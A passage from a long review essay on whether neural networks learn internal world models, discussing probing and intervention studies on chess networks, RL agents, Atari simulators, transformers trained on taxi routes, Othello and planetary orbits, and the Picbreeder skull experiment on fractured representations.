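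Some attention heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the relevant heads from using information at the destination of move 3, in most puzzles the network became much less likely to find move 1. These heads look like a model of the rules of movement, but the network did not have to learn those rules, because its designers had supplied, for every square, a list of the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move.

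*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found similar effects for move 5 and weak ones for move 7, though the effects varied greatly with the type of puzzle. Jenner and colleagues had tested only one line of play at a time. Cruz also tested puzzles with two good lines and found that disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that the network represents both.

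Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would make if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The tests for look-ahead gave broadly the same results on these puzzles as on puzzles the network solved. In 97.0% of the failed puzzles, the network's estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the right move than after the move it chose.

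The solutions to 87.3% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed its activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides the result of look-ahead. The 71.7% on its own is weaker support than it seems, because a more aggressive network would favour many of the sacrifices even without looking ahead. Still, the network's estimates of winning show that it had information favouring the right move when it played another.

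### Training on an open-ended supply of tasks

Each of these agents learned one kind of task. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (DeepMind, 2021) describes an attempt to train much more general agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world. A generator produced the terrain, objects, other players and goals. It built the goals by using "and" and "or" to combine simple relations, such as one object being near another or a player being able to see an opponent. The goals of hide-and-seek and capture the flag can both be built this way. The training process also adjusted each agent's tasks so that they were neither too easy nor too hard.

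The agents earned some reward on nearly all of the generated tasks held back for testing, and could take part in games designed by hand. When an agent did not know how to reach a goal, it often moved objects around until something worked, then stopped. This behaviour is useful in many tasks and does not require accurately predicting what each action will do.

The successor, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), added rules about what happens when objects touch, such as two objects vanishing and a third appearing in their place. The agent could not always see these rules, but it had several attempts at each task and could remember earlier ones. It often improved within a few attempts at an unfamiliar task, about as quickly as human players, without any change to its weights.

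A hidden rule of this kind is part of the environment's dynamics, so an agent that does better on its third attempt must have remembered something from the first two. It might have remembered the rule itself or only a sequence of actions that worked. A probe trained to read the rule from the agent's memory could help distinguish the two, but the published analysis of this agent is mainly about behaviour. The 2021 work examined internal states and found that they reflected the passage of time and whether the agent was in a rewarding situation, neither of which amounts to a model of the world's layout or physics.

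The 2023 agent would also be an imperfect test of what reward alone produces, because its learning algorithm trains the network to predict its own future rewards and choices as well as to act. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) also studies implicit planning by model-free agents in open-ended environments.

### Agents with a built-in simulator

Engineers can instead train a network explicitly to simulate the environment and let an agent practise inside it. IRIS and DIAMOND are two simulators for Atari games. IRIS compresses each image into 16 tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next ones. DIAMOND produces each new image by gradually removing noise. Zhang (2026) trained probes on both in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*. The table shows the highest R² that a linear probe reached in any layer for the game Breakout, in which a paddle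 bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A negative value means the probe did worse than always predicting the average.

| Source | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can read the paddle's position and the score from the image itself, so those results don't show what the simulators learned. The ball is a better test, and both simulators clearly make its position easier to read. In IRIS, however, most of this improvement happens before the transformer. Probes of the part that compresses the image already reach 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and probes of the transformer reach only 0.85. Zhang suggests that the transformer specialises in how the game changes over time, which probes of single frames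 can't fully test.

A high R² can also rest on a small share of the variation in the activations, as with the belief states in Mess3. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) describes this problem. To test whether IRIS uses the information, Zhang pushed its activations along the probe's directions and found that larger pushes changed its predictions more. But larger pushes in almost any direction would probably do the same, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The experiment also didn't measure whether the ball moved to the intended place. The edits in Sokoban are better evidence that an agent uses such information, because they produced a specific route.

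A model can still simulate a game inconsistently when probes can read the game's state from it. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024), which introduced DIAMOND, compared it with IRIS and found that the bricks and score in Breakout could change inconsistently between IRIS's generated frames. Yet the score is the property that Zhang's probes read almost perfectly.

Explicit simulators and reward-trained agents have different reasons to store information. A simulator has to reproduce whatever appears on the screen, including a score that may be irrelevant to the next action. The blind agents kept less information about their detours, and the Sokoban agent's path channels hold routes rather than a complete picture of future boards. Nobody has probed a simulator and a model-free agent on the same game closely enough to tell which has the better model of the game's dynamics.

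### Has anyone varied the range of tasks?

The controlled experiments on task diversity, which involved cities and whole numbers, used networks trained on correct answers. No published experiment appears to have done the same with agents trained by reward, by varying the range of their tasks and then probing or editing their activations.

A few experiments come close to testing whether more varied training leads agents to model their surroundings. The 2023 DeepMind work found that agents trained on a larger pool of tasks adapted better, but it measured their performance rather than any internal model. Wijmans and colleagues trained some blind agents in a single house. These learned nearly perfect routes there but failed completely in new houses, whereas agents trained in hundreds of houses learned to follow walls and find their way in unfamiliar ones. However, the single-house agents also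 differed in using a fixed coordinate system, and the researchers did not try to decode maps from their memories.

Another approach infers the world model from an agent's values, which are its estimates of future reward. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) changes one feature of a situation at a time in the survival game Crafter and observes how the agent's value changes. It concludes that the values form an implicit world model. That conclusion is too strong if it rests only on these changes, because a heuristic such as "enemies nearby are bad" could also lower the value when an enemy appears.

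Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover the dynamics more systematically. For each goal g, an agent's value for taking action a in state s should satisfy

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g),

where M(s′, g) is the reward for arriving in state s′ plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Their method takes Q and M from the agent and solves for the probabilities P.

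Suppose an action can lead to three squares, whose values M for one goal are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the action's value is 0.5, the action might always lead to the second square, or it might lead to the first and third with equal probability. A second goal, for which the squares have values 1, 0 and 1, distinguishes these cases, because the action's value is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the researcher already knows that the action always leads to the same square, the first goal is enough.

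The experiments followed this pattern. In three increasingly random versions of a small world with four rooms, 1, 4 and 20 goals respectively were enough to recover the dynamics almost perfectly. Agents that performed better also had more accurate implied models. Letcher and colleagues also recovered a model from an agent that controlled a simulated arm and had been trained on only four goals, all about position. They used this model to train a new policy that was nearly optimal at reaching particular speeds. The agent's values therefore contained information about the arm's movement that was useful for a different kind of goal from those it was trained on.

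This result comes closest to linking the range of an agent's goals to its model of the environment, but it doesn't establish that more goals improve the representation inside the network. The method uses the agent's outputs, not its activations, and recovery could improve simply because each additional goal provides another equation.

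## Why do accurate models fail tests of a coherent world model?

A network can make nearly perfect predictions without a world model if most states of its environment allow the same next steps. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

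Longer continuations expose such a program. Suppose the first column holds 990 discs in one game and 996 in another. Both games allow another disc in that column, but only the first allows five more. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about systems with finitely many states, guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves is allowed in one but not the other.

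### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues based two tests on this theorem. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network correctly identifies the continuations that are valid after one but not the other. The network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

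They applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. They represented the streets as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 street segments. Each route listed a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north", and the networks never saw a map. One set of routes contained the shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi rides, a second added simulated traffic, and a third consisted of random walks.

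In the table, recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network gets right, and precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location read by a linear probe | Same state treated alike | Different states: precision | Different states: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
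| Shortest, with traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys, but it usually treated the same intersection differently depending on how the taxi got there.

Judging this network by its low recall is partly unfair, because a perfect predictor of shortest routes should give a legal but roundabout turn almost no probability. It would therefore miss many legal continuations even if it had a flawless map. This objection doesn't apply to the compression test, because the shortest way on from an intersection doesn't depend on the route so far. With simulated traffic, the earlier route might matter, since its turns give clues about which streets are slow.

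The compression test is also strict, since one disagreement among 30 sampled continuations is enough to fail. When Vafa and colleagues considered only the next turn, the network trained on random walks scored 100% instead of 50%, so its inconsistencies appear over longer sequences of turns.

To see what kind of city these inconsistencies imply, they sampled 6,400 journeys from the network trained on random walks and used an algorithm to draw a map that fitted them. The algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a journey was otherwise impossible. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and many that would need flyovers. The map is the algorithm's reconstruction, not something found inside the network. But when they corrupted correct journeys at the network's own error rate, the algorithm drew a map much closer to the real one. The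 network's mistakes are therefore worse than the occasional errors of a network with an accurate map.

### Detours

Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones that always left a route to the destination. The table gives the share of journeys that were still valid, by the probability of a detour at each turn.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
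|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes averaged roughly 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects only about a third of journeys. Valid journeys fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a journey invalid. This is consistent with the theorem that generally capable agents contain world models, because a network that fails when a street is closed isn't generally capable.

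The network trained on random walks handled detours well even though it failed half of the compression tests. An incoherent world model can therefore be good enough for a task that seems to require a coherent one.

Training data had the same effect in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested the two original versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games treated identical boards alike 98% of the time, while the one trained on championship games never did. When each move had a 10% chance of a random detour, 97% of games stayed legal for the network trained on random games, compared with 5% for the one trained on championship games.

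Random games and routes include situations that experts and efficient drivers avoid. The random datasets were also much larger, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of this variety. But more data and a larger network did not make up for the narrow range of situations in the routes with traffic. The network trained on 31 million of these routes had 1.5 billion weights, and it did no better than the smaller network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes.

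Language models also did poorly on these tests when given puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its judgements of further statements matched in only 21% of cases. This figure exaggerates the problem, because a case counts as a failure if the judgements differ on even one of five statements. A model that made random errors in 10% of its judgements would score only 37%. GPT-4 scored lower, so it made frequent errors, but the score doesn't establish that it lacked any record of the possible arrangements.

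### From orbits to forces

A network might contain an accurate model but apply it only to the task it was trained on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore tested how networks learn new tasks. Many rules can fit a few examples, so the way a network extrapolates from them shows its inductive bias, meaning the kind of function it tends to learn. A network with a world model should favour functions of the world's state. They call the method an inductive bias probe, although it retrains the network instead of reading its activations.

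Their main example is planetary motion. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict an orbit, but Newton's law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with ellipses.

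The experiment had five steps:

1. Train a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems.
2. Label a small number of points on some orbits with the true force on the planet.
3. Continue training the network on those labels, which is called fine-tuning.
4. Record the forces that it predicts at other points.
5. Search for the formula that best fits these predictions, using addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals.

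After the first step, the network's squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planet would stay still. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1% of the force vectors in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment on the strength of the force, they searched for a formula in five samples of solar systems and got a different one each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that was given the true state and predicted each force from the two most similar labelled points led to Newton's law in all five samples.

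They also ran a more general test, fine-tuning copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

### What the nonsensical laws establish

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this, because a formula search will return a formula even when the predictions are mostly noise, and different samples of noise will produce different formulas. The safer conclusion is that the network did not extrapolate by Newton's law.

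The masses are also a problem, because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass. A network that sees only positions therefore can't work out that mass, whereas the comparison method received it directly. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by labelling two points in every test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements depend on both masses. The formula for that network was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is simpler but still wrong. The experiment on our solar system avoids the problem because they rescaled the forces along each orbit, leaving only direction and distance to learn.

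Fine-tuning a model to test it also changes its weights, which could damage the knowledge the test is supposed to detect. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) is named for this possibility. It also cites work in which networks recovered consistent dynamics from ordinary video without built-in physics, and describes the question as still intensely debated.

The results for Othello suggest that failing this probe doesn't mean the state is absent. Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned networks on 100 examples. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet when they trained both on a larger dataset to judge which colour had more discs, the one already trained on moves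 reached 95.6% accuracy and the one that started untrained reached only 75.4%. Predicting moves had evidently helped the first network learn something useful about the board.

These results are compatible if the network represents the board alongside other information, such as the latest moves. A linear probe can ignore everything but the board, while a network fine-tuned on a few examples may rely on the other information. The fine-tuned networks tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both, and their original training had rewarded telling boards apart by their legal moves. The inductive bias probe therefore tests whether the network relies on the state when it learns a new task, which is a stronger requirement than the state being readable.

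Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times. Most of the models' force predictions for the other times were poor. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the result shows that the models failed to recognise a familiar law from the data, not that they didn't know it.

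### A force law from two positions

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate token, so neighbouring bins started with unrelated random vectors. Even after the network had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. A network with such a distorted representation of space would struggle to calculate distances, let alone forces.

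In smaller experiments on waves, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33),

where D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up as the model worked from its earlier predictions, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding moderate noise to the inputs during training greatly reduced these errors. The network then predicted orbits well, but it still had no precise representation of force.

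The last change was to let it see only the two most recent positions instead of 100. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives the next position as

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM Δt² r(t) / ‖r(t)‖³,

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. For example, let GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, and suppose that a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). In a straight line, it would continue to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity takes 0.04 off the first coordinate, which puts the planet at (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. Earlier positions aren't needed.

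The table shows how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity from the networks, measured by R².

| Quantity | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When the context is long, the network apparently fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continues along it, but it calculates the force when the context is short.

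This is a good explanation of why the original network failed, but it doesn't show that the new one would pass the original test. Liu and colleagues looked for forces with linear probes instead of fine-tuning the network on them. Their task was also easier, because every orbit had the same value of GM. In the earlier simulations the sun's mass varied by up to a factor of ten, so two positions would not be enough, since they give the planet's velocity but not how strongly the sun pulls on it.

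### Is an ellipse a world model?

When GM is fixed, the ellipse and the force are closely related descriptions. Two numbers for a planet's position and two for its velocity determine its future. The ellipse's length, elongation and orientation, together with the planet's place along it and which way the planet is moving, contain the same information.

The network that fits ellipses has a world model under the definition based on readable state, because the ellipse is a latent state that a simple probe recovers. To continue along the ellipse, the network also needs a rule for how fast the planet moves at each point, so it must have at least an approximate form of the dynamics.

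Liu and colleagues argue that a world model should also capture the mechanism behind the data, and they describe curve-fitting as "effectively memorizing the training distribution". That is too harsh, since an ellipse fitted to a new planet's path predicts where that planet will go next. But curve-fitting and force-based models do differ outside the training data. For example, a short rocket burst would put a spacecraft on a new ellipse. A force-based network that uses only the last two positions could predict the new path correctly almost at once, while a network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would still be using points from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would do better in unfamiliar situations.

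Accuracy alone favours fitting an ellipse over representing the force. Networks with longer contexts made smaller errors, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. The precise force representation appeared when the networks received only a small part of the past, which made their predictions worse.

### The same picture from different networks

In both sets of experiments, the networks' behaviour eventually exposed a problem. But Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can be poorly organised inside even if its output is right for every possible input.

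Each of their networks draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre as input and outputs that pixel's colour. Every internal neuron also has a value at every pixel, so a picture can show the neuron's complete behaviour.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourites from 15 pictures and the site bred new ones from them. Breeding changed the weights of the networks that drew the pictures and sometimes added neurons. Nobody had set a target, and one line of descent eventually led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and used gradient descent to train it to draw the same skull. The retrained network's picture looked identical to the original.

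The Picbreeder network had left-right symmetric patterns from the early layers onward, and separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight could make the skull open its mouth or wink. The network trained by gradient descent had no symmetric pattern before its output layer, and changing any of its weights distorted the picture. The contrast remained when Kumar and colleagues changed many weights at once in random directions, so it doesn't depend on changing weights one at a time.

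They call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity, such as the shape shared by the two halves of the skull, in several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that should vary separately affect one another. They hypothesise that training for a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, and that these make it harder for networks to generalise, create and learn.

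The order of discovery may explain the difference. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later features built on that symmetry. Gradient descent instead optimized for the finished picture from the start. The evolutionary algorithm is probably not the whole explanation, because in an earlier study it produced bloated networks when it had to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets.

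### How far the skull generalises

This is weak evidence about large models. A picture has no changing state, so the experiment tests how a network stores a regularity, not whether it tracks a world. The network also learned only one picture and saw every pixel in training, so using the symmetry could hardly improve its score once it had fitted both halves. A network trained to draw thousands of skulls would benefit more from storing their common structure once. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on two, four or eight skulls to see whether the representation becomes unified, but say that more examples might instead make it more fractured.

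Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. A later model could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. These failures might come from separate mechanisms for the same operation, or from a shared mechanism that receives unreliable input in less familiar cases.

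GPT-4 got the animal sums right. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model's internal representations could still be fractured when its answers are correct, as they are in the network that draws the skull. This is possible, but it means that better behaviour can't count against the hypothesis, so testing it requires looking inside the models. The best internal evidence they cite is that Othello-GPT uses a collection of local rules, which together produce a usable representation of the board.

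Gradient descent doesn't always produce fractured representations. The small transformers of Shai and colleagues, for example, learned to track five independent processes separately.

Changing the training method can also make a network's activations more regular. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a second network learns to compress the first network's activations, and the first is rewarded for making them easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular internal patterns. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained with the method generalised in about one-twelfth as many steps as one trained only with a penalty on large weights. This is encouraging evidence that more regular activations help learning, but it comes from very small networks and one kind of task.

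### Which premises the failures strike

The argument from compression assumes that no shortcut predicts the data as well as a world model does, and the taxi networks are evidence mainly against this premise. On efficient routes, a shortcut evidently predicts almost as well, because the situations in which it would fail hardly ever occur. Those situations should be much more common in random walks, and the network trained on random walks did far better on the coherence tests. Its remaining inconsistencies are harder to explain by narrow data. They suggest that training doesn't reliably find the simplest account of the data, even when the data cover the whole city.

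The orbit experiments challenge a different part of the same argument. Even if training finds a short description of the data, it may not be the one a physicist would choose. Ellipses describe undisturbed orbits very well, and the training task didn't require the model to represent forces. This result is consistent with the argument from task diversity, which doesn't predict a shared model when there is only one kind of task.

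One premise of the argument from selection is that gradient descent favours a well-organised solution when one is available. The skull is the clearest problem for this premise. The Picbreeder weights are a well-organised solution in the same architecture, but gradient descent found a disorganised one with the same output. The result also counts against a general simplicity bias, at least if simplicity means reusing structure.

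None of these experiments trained one network on many kinds of task, so they do not test the main claim of the argument from task diversity. The closest test is Park's seven-task network, which learned new cities through the distance task but could not use them in its other tasks. That failure is evidence against the premise that training will reuse a shared state whenever reuse would be simpler.
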